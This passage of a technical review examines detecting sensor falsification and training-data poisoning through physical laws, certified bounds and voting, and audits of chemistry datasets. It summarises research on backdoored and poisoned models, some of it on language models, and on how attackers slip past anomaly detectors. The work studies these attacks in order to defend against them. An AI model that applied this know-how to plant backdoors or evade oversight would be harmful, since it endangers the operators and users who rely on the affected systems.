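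Whether part of a grid's state can be recovered depends on how many meters respond to a particular angle. Only four respond to the angle at the end of a single line. If an attacker falsifies two of them consistently, the other two still contradict them and the residual test may well raise an alarm, but the readings fit two different states equally well, each implying two false meters. Corrupting 2 of 1,122 meters can therefore be enough to make part of the state unrecoverable.

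Operators of a live system can also use physical watermarking, which means adding a small secret signal to the controls and checking that its effect appears in the sensor readings. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues point out that this can't work for a pedestrian counter, because the operator can't influence what it measures. Watermarking also can't authenticate an archive collected without a watermark.

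### How much damage a law prevents

Even an attacker who knows the conservation law has to keep false readings consistent with it, which rules out some falsifications. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues measured how much this helps, using six years of hourly data from Melbourne's public pedestrian counters. The 58 counters cover only 1.18% of the network's 9,842 one-way street segments, which meet at 4,013 junctions. A model estimates the number of walkers on every segment and corrects its estimates as new counts arrive. It assumes that people don't appear or vanish at a junction, with a limited allowance for places such as building entrances and transit stops, where they effectively do.

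The detector's score has two parts. The first measures how far the counts are from the model's prediction, and the second is the conservation residual of the estimated flows, multiplied by a weight λ. Setting λ to zero removes the conservation check. The researchers calibrated both versions to a false-alarm rate of about 1%, so that neither gained an advantage by raising more false alarms.

They then simulated an attacker who knows the model and its alarm threshold, controls a given number of counters, and tries to distort the estimated flows as much as possible without triggering an alarm. They measured the damage as the share of the city's pedestrian-hours that the model misattributes. The attack margin is the proportion of this worst-case damage that the law prevents:

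attack margin = 1 − (damage with the law) / (damage without it)

With one compromised counter, the attacker could misattribute 9.4% of pedestrian-hours without the conservation law and 4.3% with it, a margin of 0.54. With 20 compromised counters, about a third of the total, the attacker could misattribute 62.8% without the law and about 51% with it, a margin of 0.19. An attacker who controls many counters can report false counts that nearly balance across a whole neighborhood, just as an attacker who controls all three meters can report a false flow for the pipe.

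The law must describe the real network. With five compromised counters, the margin was 0.39, but it fell to 0.09 when the researchers replaced the street graph with a distance graph, which links nearby segments. The distance graph still detected simple attacks almost as well, because nearby streets tend to have similar traffic. However, an attacker can fake similar counts on nearby streets more easily than conservation along the actual streets. Many detectors that use a network's structure may therefore work well in ordinary tests but do little to stop an attacker who knows how they work.

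The researchers also had to use the law both when they trained the model and when they scored new counts. Using it in only one of these steps gave margins of 0.15 and 0.21. With the law in both, the detector took a median of 31 hours to flag a coordinated attack on five counters, compared with 95 hours for the same model without the law and 93 for the best published detector they tested. Adding the law increased the model's average prediction error by only 1.5%.

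This protection comes from combining the conservation law with what the model has learned about normal traffic and with a limit on how many people can enter or leave at each junction. Conservation alone is not enough because almost all the streets have no counter, so nearly any set of counts probably fits some pattern of walkers that balances. In the chemical engineers' terms, the readings have very little redundancy. When the researchers removed the limit at junctions, the model could account for any imbalance as people coming out of buildings, and the conservation constraint stopped working.

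The margins are also estimates. The search finds a damaging attack but not necessarily the worst one, and the researchers acknowledge that a better attack algorithm would lower the margin. Every detector had difficulty with slow changes. When false counts drifted away from the truth over 30 days, the detector that used the conservation law took a median of 79 hours to detect the attack, and it failed to detect 26% of the attacks within a week. Real changes can also be mistaken for attacks. During the first month of the pandemic, when pedestrian numbers collapsed, the detector flagged 42% of hours although nobody had tampered with the data.

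The method depends on an uncorrupted archive. The researchers set the initial alarm threshold using data from the second half of 2022 and assume no counter was compromised then. They describe this assumption as unverifiable and as the method's weakest point, because an attacker who can change the archive can invalidate the guarantee before the detector runs.

### Poisoning the detector

False data injection distorts the current state estimate, but the same false readings can also poison a model trained later. If they pass the residual test, they enter the archive as normal data, and a detector trained on that archive learns to classify them as normal.

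Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Autoencoder-Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Against Data Poisoning*, trained attack detectors on poisoned data from simulated power grids with 14, 39 and 118 buses. They generated false readings with six kinds of attack that get past the usual residual test, labeled them benign, and made them 10, 20 or 30% of the training data. At 30%, detection rates fell by 17–29% for simpler machine-learning models, 10–21% for deep neural networks, and 9–11% for a graph neural network, which takes the grid's layout into account.

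Their own detector lost only 1.6–3.7%. It is a graph autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal readings and flags those it reconstructs badly. Because it trains only on readings labeled benign, without examples of attacks, it depends less on correct labels, though those readings can still include poison. The researchers also chose attacks that pass the residual test, not ones designed to defeat the autoencoder.

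Kravchik and colleagues studied an attacker who knows how the detector works. Plants change over time, so operators often retrain a detector on recent data, excluding anything that triggered an alarm. This exclusion is a form of data sanitization, but an attacker can get around it by shifting one sensor's readings a little at a time. The shifts gradually change what the detector treats as normal until it accepts a reading it would once have flagged. For example, the attacker might want to report a low water level in a full tank so that the pumps keep filling it until it overflows.

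The researchers simulated seven such attacks using data from a small water-treatment plant built for security research. When the detector examined only two time steps at a time, they hid all seven. With windows of 10, 20 or 30 time steps, they hid six, but usually needed more poisoned data. For one attack, the number of poisoned samples needed rose from one to 15 with the longest window. A stricter alarm threshold also made poisoning harder, and in this dataset the researchers could tighten it considerably without causing false alarms.

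An earlier study, *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), found that an autoencoder trained on data from the same plant resisted poisoning for all ten of the relevant attacks. It suggested that such detectors might be more robust than those used for images or malware. This was probably too optimistic, given the attacks that later succeeded.

Knowing the detector still mattered. Kravchik and colleagues created poison for an autoencoder and tried it on a different type of neural network with 70 combinations of settings. It failed every time, although it reduced the second network's residuals by a similar amount. Poisoning can also be harder in a live plant, because the controllers respond to the false readings and may disturb other measurements, exposing the attack. An attacker who edits archived data avoids this problem because no controllers respond to the changes.

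Other researchers have attacked archives and alarm thresholds directly. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Du and colleagues on corrupting archived records of electricity demand before anyone trains a detector on them, with changes limited by a "physics-informed budget". They also cite Islam and colleagues, who in 2025 poisoned the calculation that sets a detector's alarm threshold. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of research on power grids, describes similar effects on systems that detect disrupted smart meters and electricity theft. *Mitigating Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on CPS Anomaly Detection*, by Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee, proposes a threshold-learning method that provably limits the effect of poisoning, and tests it on data from real smart meters.

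### A wrong number in the equations

Someone can change the numbers in the software that applies a physical law, although poisoned data can't change the law itself. In *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, McShannon and Dietrich (2026) studied what happens when those numbers are wrong.

A physics-informed neural network learns to solve a differential equation. Its training loss is the average squared residual of the equation at many points, plus a penalty for violating the boundary conditions and, if the problem changes over time, the initial conditions. The loss measures only how well the network satisfies the equation and conditions it was given, though engineers often treat a low loss as evidence that the solution is physically correct.

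In one test, McShannon and Dietrich trained networks on a standard problem in fluid dynamics, the flow inside a square cavity whose lid slides sideways. The flow depends on the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity. They trained some networks with the intended value of 400 and others with 800. The networks with the wrong value had a lower average loss, 0.0071 compared with 0.0088 for the clean ones, but their solutions differed from the clean solutions by 71%. Anyone who chose between them by training loss would have picked the wrong model. A mistake in a configuration file would have the same effect as a deliberate attack.

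The researchers tried six ways of detecting the changed Reynolds number, and none worked reliably in every case. One was to check that the fluid is incompressible, which means that as much fluid flows into any small region as flows out. This conservation law doesn't contain the Reynolds number, so a correct flow at 800 satisfies it just as well as a correct flow at 400. The corruption therefore moves the data from one permitted state to another, like adding H c to the readings of a power grid. Any remaining violation mostly reflects how accurately the network has solved its equation. The corrupted networks violated the law more than the clean ones when the Reynolds number was changed from 100 to 150, but less when it was changed from 400 to 800.

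Testing a network against the equation it should have learned was more useful. When the researchers calculated the residual of a network trained at 150 using the intended value of 100, it was 3.3 times that of a clean network. However, this test requires some idea of how large a clean network's residual should be, and the signal weakened at higher Reynolds numbers. Comparing horizontal velocities with published benchmark values also revealed the error, since the corrupted network's were about twice as far from the benchmark as the clean network's.

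The method that worked best needs no clean network or outside data. McShannon and Dietrich kept the trained network fixed and calculated its residual for 31 values of the parameter. The residual should be smallest near the value used in training. For three networks trained at a Reynolds number of 100, the minimum fell between 100 and 105, and for three trained at 150, it fell between 145 and 155. The method also recovered the altered parameter in two other equations, one for a simplified fluid and one for a substance that drifts and spreads.

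They didn't report a sweep for the case that had produced the misleadingly low loss, in which the Reynolds number changed from 400 to 800. The method also requires the defender to know which parameter might be wrong and to have a trustworthy record of its intended value. If an attacker has changed that record to match the corrupted model, the minimum will be where the defender expects it.

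## What theory says about finding poison in a training set

Engineers know the equations that govern an industrial plant or a power grid, so they can prove which false readings a check against those equations will miss. Most parts of their method have counterparts for training sets, but each counterpart is weaker.

| In a plant | In a training set | Where the match weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Meter reading | A feature or label in a training example | One contributor often supplies every value in a record |
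| Conservation law | A rule that records must obey, or the set of examples a filter accepts | Few labels obey an exact law |
| Residual | Anomaly score, such as distance from the class average | A genuine but unusual example also scores high |
| Spare meters | A second annotator, a duplicate, an outside database | Most examples have only one label |

No equation gives the diagnosis from the pixels of a skin photograph, which is why a model has to be trained to make it. Without an equation there is no residual to check, so a detector has to use an anomaly score instead, which measures only how unusual an example is. A correctly labeled photograph of a rare disease can therefore look more suspicious than a carefully made poisoned example.

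Training examples are also mostly unrelated to one another, so most labels are not redundant. A wrong sensor reading in an industrial plant contradicts readings elsewhere, but changing the diagnosis on one photograph contradicts nothing in the other photographs unless one of them is a duplicate.

The third difference is that the harm lies in the trained model. Engineers can calculate how much a meter that reads 7 units too high distorts the estimated flow, but a poisoned example does damage only through training, in combination with thousands of others. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) looked for the smallest group of planted images that could make an attack succeed. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Only 8% of 500 planted images were responsible for the attack's success when they trained a network from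 scratch, compared with about 90% when they retrained only the last layer of an existing network. Discarding the examples with the highest loss mostly removed clean data, because the harmful images were not the ones that the model fitted worst.

### Limiting what undetected poison can do

A defender who can't be sure of finding the poison may still be able to limit its effect. Steinhardt and colleagues treat a filter as a set F of allowed examples. They ask how much damage poison inside F can do, because an attacker who knows the filter will place all the poison there.

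Suppose there are n clean examples and the attacker adds rn more, so r = 0.03 means 3% poison. Write ℓ(θ; x, y) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on an example with features x and label y. Leaving aside the usual penalty on large parameters, the trained model's average loss on the clean data is at most

(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + r · max ℓ(θ; x, y)

where the sum runs over the clean examples and the maximum over everything in F. This is true for any θ, including one that the defender never uses.

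The argument takes three steps. First, losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean examples is no more than its loss on the clean and poisoned examples together. Second, training minimizes that combined loss, so any other θ would have one at least as high. Third, no poisoned example can add more to the combined loss of θ than the worst point in F would. The defender can therefore search for the θ that minimizes the expression. For linear classifiers with the usual losses, this is a convex problem, which standard software can solve.

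With the hinge loss, a common choice for such classifiers, every wrong answer has a loss of at least 1, so the error rate can't exceed the average loss. Suppose r is 0.03 and some θ has an average clean loss of 0.05 and a loss of 2 on the worst allowed example. The bound is 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11, so no attack inside F can push the error on the clean data above 11%. If F also contains an example with a loss of 30, the bound for that θ rises to 0.95, which is too high to be useful.

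Extending the bound to new data requires assuming that the dataset is large enough for the loss on clean training data to be close to the loss on test data, and that the genuine outliers the filter discards don't matter much to the model. The derivation also assumes that training finds the true minimum. This is reasonable for a linear classifier, but no one can guarantee it for a deep network.

Everything above treats F as fixed in advance. If the defender fits the filter to the poisoned data, the attacker can influence F as well as choose points inside it. This is why the filters protected the model much better with the true class averages than with averages taken from poisoned data in the experiment on handwritten ones and sevens. One filter measured examples along the line joining the two averages, and the poison moved the averages until the filter stopped working. Poison can't change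 a conservation law or a logical rule in this way.

Steinhardt and colleagues also studied text classifiers that represent an email or a film review by the number of times each word occurs. Logically, every count must be a non-negative integer. They left this rule out of the upper bound because searching over whole numbers is much harder. The bound remains valid without the rule, since a larger F can only raise the maximum, but it may be too pessimistic. Their attack obeyed the rule and raised the test error on the IMDB film reviews from 12% to 23% with 3% poison, even though the filter used the true averages.

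They didn't run the same attack with and without the rule, so the results don't show how much damage the rule prevented. The results do show that a great deal of damage was still possible. The IMDB data has 89,527 word counts for each review, and the rule accepts any combination of whole numbers, including combinations that no reviewer would write. Text classifiers also remained vulnerable to the later attacks in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, which followed the same rule.

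### A backdoor can look like an ordinary feature

The bound applies to a model's average error, which a backdoor barely changes. To stop a backdoor, the defender has to find the examples that carry the trigger or keep the model from learning the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that finding those examples is impossible in general without some assumption about the data or the attack.

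Researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, without changing the labels. A model trained on the altered data was more likely to predict "cat" when someone added a hat to a picture of something else. The hat worked as a trigger even though a photograph of a cat in a hat, labeled "cat", is plausible and correctly labeled.

An attacker may not need to change the dataset at all. Models trained on the ordinary ImageNet data associate a tennis ball with the "tennis ball" class so strongly that adding a small one to another picture can change the model's prediction. Antlers do the same for the "deer" class in CIFAR-10. The difference between a planted hat and a naturally occurring tennis ball is how they got into the data, so an algorithm that sees only the data has no basis for calling the first a backdoor and the second a feature.

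Classical statistics can handle planted outliers because it assumes a shape for the clean data, such as a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues show that existing defenses rely on other assumptions, often unstated. Some assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's internal representation, but an attacker who knows this can make poison that blends in. Others assume that the trigger is small, but it can be as large as a hat. Still others assume that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones, but training on clean-label poison can improve it.

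Their own assumption is that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as anything that is either present in an example or absent from it. Let g(k) be the average output of models trained with exactly k examples that contain the feature, measured on other examples that contain it. (The output here is how strongly a model favors an example's given label.) The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

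s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Adding one more photograph of a rare dog breed considerably improves a model's answers on that breed, while adding one more photograph with grass in it changes almost nothing. A backdoor's trigger does nothing without poisoned examples and works well with all of them, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between, and the backdoor should be strong by this measure. If some natural feature is stronger still, they argue, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, so a defense has no reason to flag the planted one instead.

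To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training example affects the output on every other. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly reinforce one another. In the first of eight experiments, 1.5% of the images carried a trigger and a false label, and an undefended model got only 19.9% of triggered test images right. After the researchers removed the highest-scoring 10% of the training set and retrained, the new model got 85.1% right. Accuracy on clean images fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. At least 85% of the removed images were clean, because only 1.5% of the training set was poisoned.

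The assumption failed in one experiment. The researchers tested it by scoring how well estimated strength ranked the planted images above the clean ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Seven experiments scored 97 or more, but one with 5% poison scored 60.9. A random half of that dataset contained about 1,250 planted images, enough for a model to learn the trigger completely, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. With random subsets of 30% instead of half, the score rose to 99.3.

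The argument for the assumption shows only that g rises steeply somewhere, which may not be where the defender measures it. A defender who doesn't know how much poison there is may have to try several subset sizes and train many more models for each. A clean dataset also has a strongest feature, so a defender who always removes the top tenth of examples will sometimes delete useful ones without removing any poison.

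### What a law can add

The indistinguishability argument implies that a defender needs some assumption about clean data to detect poison. A physical or logical law is a natural candidate because independent evidence supports it. Such a law helps most when it determines the label from the features, because a defender can then recompute any label and discard the wrong ones. This stops label flipping and any backdoor that depends on false labels, but not clean-label poison.

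Checking a law that restricts only the features can add little protection. Suppose a linear classifier is trained on flow records, the genuine records all satisfy a mass balance, and a filter measures each record's distance from the true class average. If an attacker's record violates the balance but passes the filter, the nearest record that satisfies the balance also passes, because it is no farther from the class average. This second record is also at least as hard for the model to fit, because the model could use a violation found only in the poison to fit the poison without changing its answers on genuine records.

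So for every poisoned set that breaks the law, some set that obeys it gives a combined loss at least as high. Adding the mass balance to the filter therefore does not change the certified bound. This reasoning applies only to linear models, linear laws and filters of this type, and the law would still catch careless poison. But it shows that a true and exact law can reject many possible records without reducing the damage a well-informed attacker can do.

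In the study of Melbourne's pedestrian counters, conservation did reduce the damage by about half when the attacker controlled one counter. The law tied the false count to counts on other streets that the attacker couldn't change. A single training record usually has no comparable link, because the same person supplied all of it. A law is therefore more useful when it connects the suspect values to something from another source, such as an independent measurement of the same reactor. No such law exists for the example of the cat in the hat, because cats can wear hats.

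### Proofs that poison is, or isn't, detectable

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the claim that backdoors are indistinguishable from features. It proves that any effective poisoning of a dataset leaves a trace that a statistical test can find. The proof holds however much computing power the attacker has, and the test runs in a reasonable time.

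The two results are compatible because this one is about detecting whether somebody has poisoned a data source that was once clean. Samples from before the attack provide the assumption about clean data that Khaddaj and colleagues say every defense needs. A naturally occurring tennis ball is not a counterexample, since nobody changed the dataset. The result guarantees only that detection is better than guessing, which may be far from good enough when poison is rare. It also requires the defender to have a sample that the attacker never touched, just as the Melbourne detector required an uncorrupted archive.

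Some backdoors are provably undetectable, but the attackers in those proofs do more than supply data. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, show how a malicious trainer can plant one in a large class of networks. The backdoored and honestly trained models are statistically almost identical, even to someone who can read every weight. Checking the training data could not reveal such a backdoor, because the data can be clean. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reports that no earlier attack through data alone has a formal guarantee this strong, and that poisoning can leave separable traces in what the model learns.

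Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, explains that a poisoner can't create a backdoor that works like a digital signature, which is easy to produce with a secret key and infeasible to forge without it. Such a backdoor would respond to endless new triggers that only the attacker could create, and a defender could never work out the rule behind them.

Kaneko proves that an attacker cannot install a backdoor whose rule is too hard for the defender to learn if the rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. In that case, the training procedure has learned the rule from a finite set of labeled examples. A defender with the same number of inputs from the same distribution, each labeled by whether it sets off the backdoor, can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

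Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together with more examples. When the rule was an instance of a problem cryptographers believe is hard, both stayed at chance.

The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, so it doesn't help a defender discover that a backdoor exists. It also excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimized, including much clean-label poison.

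### Voting instead of detecting

Training several models on separate data can protect against poison even when nobody finds it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only the example's content, such as the sum of its pixel values. Adding or removing an example therefore changes only one part, and so at most one model's vote.

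Suppose that 250 models classify a picture, with 150 voting for "cat", 60 for "dog" and 40 for other classes. One inserted example can at most turn a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which narrows the lead of 90 by two. After 45 insertions, the vote could be tied at 105 each. Ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed order, so 45 inserted examples cannot change the answer if "cat" comes first. If "dog" comes first, the guarantee is 44. In general, the number of insertions or deletions that a prediction is certain to withstand is

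⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the new version may land in a different part. The same vote therefore withstands 22 altered examples.

The guarantee doesn't depend on what the poison looks like or what the attacker knows. An attacker can study the assignment formula and choose which models to corrupt, but each inserted example still affects only one model. Voting also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger doesn't already work on a model trained on clean data, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), but it doesn't protect against the tennis ball.

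Accuracy falls because each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. In the table, the certificate is the largest number of insertions or deletions for which the vote is guaranteed to stay correct on at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
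| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 photographs | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| German traffic signs, 39,209 images | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |

Models can learn digits from a few dozen examples, so the vote remains accurate and withstands hundreds of changes. Photographs are harder to learn. With 250 models, each learns from about 200 pictures and the vote is right only 55.65% of the time, while the ordinary networks that Khaddaj and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 reached about 87%. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to rare features, which appear in only a handful of examples and so are missing from most models' share of the data. A lead of 150 to 60 is far better than the typical result on this dataset, where the median certificate is 5.

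The method also scales poorly to very large collections. A certificate can't exceed half the number of models, since even a unanimous vote can change once half of them change their predictions. To withstand the roughly 40,000 images that an attacker could have controlled in LAION-400M, a defender would need at least 80,000 models, each trained on about 5,000 images.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) improved the certificates by giving the models overlapping parts of the data, but there may be a limit to how much poison any defense can tolerate. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. For a learner that needs 1,000 examples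 and a dataset of 50,000, that is on the order of 50 poisoned examples. The paper verifies the conjecture in several cases. If it holds in general, voting with the most data-efficient learner available is already close to the best possible defense, and tolerating more poison requires a learner that needs fewer clean examples.

Certificates can be larger when part of the data is trusted. Levine and Feizi also considered an attacker who can change labels but not pictures. Each model can then train on all the pictures without their labels, and needs only its own share of the labels to learn the classes. With 250 models on CIFAR-10, the vote was right 90.33% of the time, and the median certificate rose from 5 insertions or deletions to 124 changed labels.

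## Audits of scientific datasets using physical laws

The forces on the atoms of a molecule are among the few training labels that must obey an exact law. Chemists train models called machine-learned interatomic potentials to predict these forces and the energy of each arrangement of atoms. The labels come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics. If nothing outside a molecule pushes on it, the forces on its atoms must sum to zero in every direction, since otherwise the molecule would accelerate by itself. Labels that break this rule contain errors from the numerical shortcuts that make millions of calculations feasible, not from an attacker.

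### Forces that should sum to zero

Kuryla, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?*, applied this check to widely used molecular datasets. For each structure, they added up the forces on all the atoms and divided the size of the total by the number of atoms. They set the threshold empirically at 1 meV/Å per atom (a thousandth of an electronvolt per ångström, a unit of force). When they recomputed forces more carefully, structures above the threshold tended to have errors of more than 1 meV/Å in the individual force components.

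To measure those errors, they drew 1,000 random structures from each of four datasets and recomputed the forces. They used the same physical approximations as the original calculations but stricter numerical settings, so the differences reflect numerical error and not the limits of DFT. The table gives the root-mean-square difference, in which large errors dominate because the differences are squared before averaging.

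| Dataset | Structures below the threshold | Error found on recomputing |
|---|---|---|
| ANI-1x, large basis set | 0.1% | 33.2 meV/Å |
| AIMNet2 | 42.8% | 4.80 meV/Å |
| Transition1x | 60.8% | 26.9 meV/Å |
| SPICE | 98.6% | 1.73 meV/Å |

The worst result in the table is for the part of ANI-1x computed with a large basis set. A basis set is the collection of mathematical functions that describes the electrons, and a larger one should give more accurate forces. However, the small-basis part of ANI-1x has negligible net forces. The net forces in the large-basis part, and in AIMNet2 and Transition1x, came from an approximation that older versions of the program ORCA used to speed up the calculation. They disappeared when the researchers switched the approximation off.

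Datasets with higher pass rates don't always have smaller errors. Transition1x structures pass more often than those in AIMNet2, but the dataset's error is more than five times as large. A few outliers cause this difference, and without them Transition1x's error falls from 26.9 to 4.01 meV/Å. The overall error would be about 26.9 meV/Å if one force component in a hundred were wrong by about 270 meV/Å and the rest by about 4. In ANI-1x, by contrast, most forces have large errors.

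Checking net forces is a good way to find the structures with the largest errors. Kuryla and colleagues also recomputed every SPICE structure with a total net force above 50 meV/Å. These generally had larger errors than the random sample, and some force components were wrong by tens of thousands of meV/Å, often in molecules containing bromine or iodine. A random sample of 1,000 structures would probably have missed most of them.

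### A zero sum with wrong forces

A structure with wrong forces can still pass, because errors on different atoms can cancel, just as errors on different streams can cancel in a plant balance. The law gives only three equations, one per direction, however many atoms there are. If each of the 81 force components in a 27-atom molecule had an independent error of about 3 meV/Å, the net force would typically be about 3 × √81 = 27 meV/Å, or 1 meV/Å per atom, which is right at the threshold. Many structures with net forces between 0.001 and 1 meV/Å per atom had errors above 1 meV/Å in their force components.

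Forces can pass the net-force check and still be inaccurate. With the same approximation switched on, a newer version of ORCA gives net forces of around 0.00001 meV/Å per atom, far below the threshold, but the approximation still changed the forces in the AIMNet2 sample by 2.21 meV/Å. OMol25, a dataset of 100 million structures, was computed with this generation of ORCA and the same approximation. Its net forces are zero to within numerical precision, but that doesn't show that the individual forces are equally accurate.

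A nonzero net force doesn't show which atom's force is wrong, just as a single plant balance doesn't show which meter is wrong. Data reconciliation would also spread the error across the atoms. If the force on one atom in a ten-atom molecule is wrong by 50 meV/Å, subtracting the average force from every atom brings the sum to zero but leaves the bad atom's force wrong by 45 meV/Å and the other nine wrong by 5 meV/Å. DFT programs often remove the net force automatically, so an auditor needs to know whether the program has already done this.

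### Whether filtering by net force helps the model

Kuryla and colleagues compare the label errors with the models' errors, but they didn't retrain a model on filtered data. They judge that label errors of 4.8 meV/Å begin to matter and that errors of around 30 meV/Å will significantly limit accuracy, because general-purpose potentials now have force errors as low as 10 meV/Å. They acknowledge that a model might cope with noisy training data, but noise in the test data would still make its accuracy hard to measure.

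Sahoo, Maraschin and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Insights into CO dimerization at electrified Cu interfaces*. They built Open Catalyst 2025, a dataset of 7.8 million calculations on catalyst surfaces in contact with liquids. For about 300,000 of these, they compared the forces with those from more tightly converged calculations and found that net force correlated strongly with force error. Energies were largely unaffected, so a large net force is weak evidence of an error in the same structure's energy label. For training, they kept only calculations with a total net force below 1 eV/Å. For their average system of 144 atoms, this is about 7 meV/Å per atom, seven times looser than Kuryla's threshold.

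Sahoo and colleagues report, to their surprise, that models trained on the unfiltered data could still predict the more accurate forces. If so, the filter may matter less for training than one would expect. However, the plot they cite for this shows a model trained on the filtered data, according to its caption, so it can't settle the question.

Such models would plausibly tolerate net forces because many of them calculate an energy from the atoms' relative positions, then derive the forces from how that energy changes. These forces always sum to zero, so the model cannot reproduce a net force in its labels. It can reproduce systematic errors that cancel, which the check misses. If this explanation is right, the check would be most useful as a warning that a calculation went wrong in other ways too.

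Researchers use the filter anyway because it takes almost no effort. *Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential for the MoS2/Sapphire System* (2026) discarded structures with a net force above 1 eV/Å along any axis and structures with atoms impossibly close together.

### Metals with impossible charges

A metal–organic framework (MOF) is a porous crystal in which organic molecules, called linkers, join metal atoms or clusters. Chemists search MOF databases for materials that could capture carbon dioxide or store gas, and they train models on the same databases. Most experimental structures come from X-ray diffraction, which detects hydrogen poorly. Software then removes solvent from the pores, and sometimes also ions that belong to the crystal.

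A crystal is neutral overall, so the positive charges on its metals must balance the negative charges on everything else, and missing atoms upset that balance. MOSAEC, an algorithm for finding faulty structures, calculates the charges of the linkers and other attached molecules, then assigns the metals whatever oxidation state (roughly, the charge on the atom) makes the structure neutral. If that state is impossible or almost never seen for the metal, atoms are probably missing.

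*Hunting Structural Demons in Digital Reticular Chemistry* (Chung and Lah, 2026) describes a crystal whose database entry implied that yttrium had a charge of 7+, although yttrium has only three electrons to lose. The record was missing the hydrogen atoms of two water molecules attached to the metal, so each molecule looked like a bare oxygen ion with a charge of 2−. The calculation raised yttrium from 3+ to 7+ to balance the four added negative charges. In another crystal, automated cleaning had removed positive ions from the pores, so zinc appeared to be 3+ instead of 2+.

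*Alarming structural error rates in MOF databases used in data driven workflows* (2024) introduced MOSAEC, an algorithm that flags structural errors, and applied it to 14 databases with more than 1.9 million structures. The error rate exceeded 40% in most of them. In a manual check of about 16,000 structures, MOSAEC's flags were right 95% of the time.

The algorithm is less reliable when it passes a structure than when it flags one. Gibaldi, Kapeliukha and colleagues (2025) report in *MOSAEC-DB* that it is right about 85% of the time when it passes a structure. Many of the misses involve metals with several common oxidation states. For example, if a copper framework has lost its negative ions, the calculation may give copper a charge of 1+ when the real value is 2+. Both states are common for copper, so the structure passes. The same kind of error with yttrium or zinc would be much easier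 to catch.

Some of the databases hold hypothetical structures that software assembled from building blocks. Many of these blocks came from experimental databases, so one block with a missing atom can introduce the same error into thousands of new structures. Counting each faulty structure separately therefore overstates the number of original mistakes, although each is still a bad training example.

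Rules can also reject unusual structures that are correct. Chung and Lah describe MOFClassifier, a neural network trained on validated structures, which recovered some structures that rule-based checks had wrongly flagged. One was Cu-BTC, a well-known framework whose exposed metal atoms break a rule written for more typical crystals.

### Repairing a structure

MOSAEC can only flag a structure as probably wrong, so MOSAEC-DB excludes the flagged structures. The database also excludes structures with overlapping atoms or too many bonds, which leaves more than 124,000.

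*MOFChecker* (Jin, Jablonka and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that can repair some structures because it estimates the metal's oxidation state from the surrounding atoms, using a machine-learning model, rather than assuming that the crystal is neutral and solving for the metal's charge. The tool then adds the charges of the other components and checks whether the total is zero. If it isn't, the size of the total helps to show what is missing. For the yttrium crystal, the total would be −4, which matches four missing hydrogen ions.

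MOFChecker compares each structure with the chemical formula in its original crystal record to check for missing ions. It can restore missing ions, hydrogen atoms and some linkers, and typically repairs about half of the faulty structures. In CoRE2014, a popular database, 32.5% of structures failed the charge check, 11.8% failed a geometry check, and 38.0% failed at least one of the two. Jin and colleagues examined 200 structures that had passed and found that 97.5% were correct. Of 300 that had failed, 92% were faulty.

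A repaired structure will pass the charge check whether or not the repair is right, because the tool chose the repair to make the charges balance. Chung and Lah discuss a nickel framework whose correct structure even an expert can't be sure of. Two nickel atoms contribute a charge of 4+, and three linkers contribute 6− if they have lost all their acidic hydrogens, so the crystal needs two more positive charges to be neutral. These could be hydrogen ions still attached to the linkers, as the published structure assumes, or other positive ions in the pores that the diffraction data didn't resolve. Both versions are neutral, and neither the record nor the paper contains enough information to choose between them.

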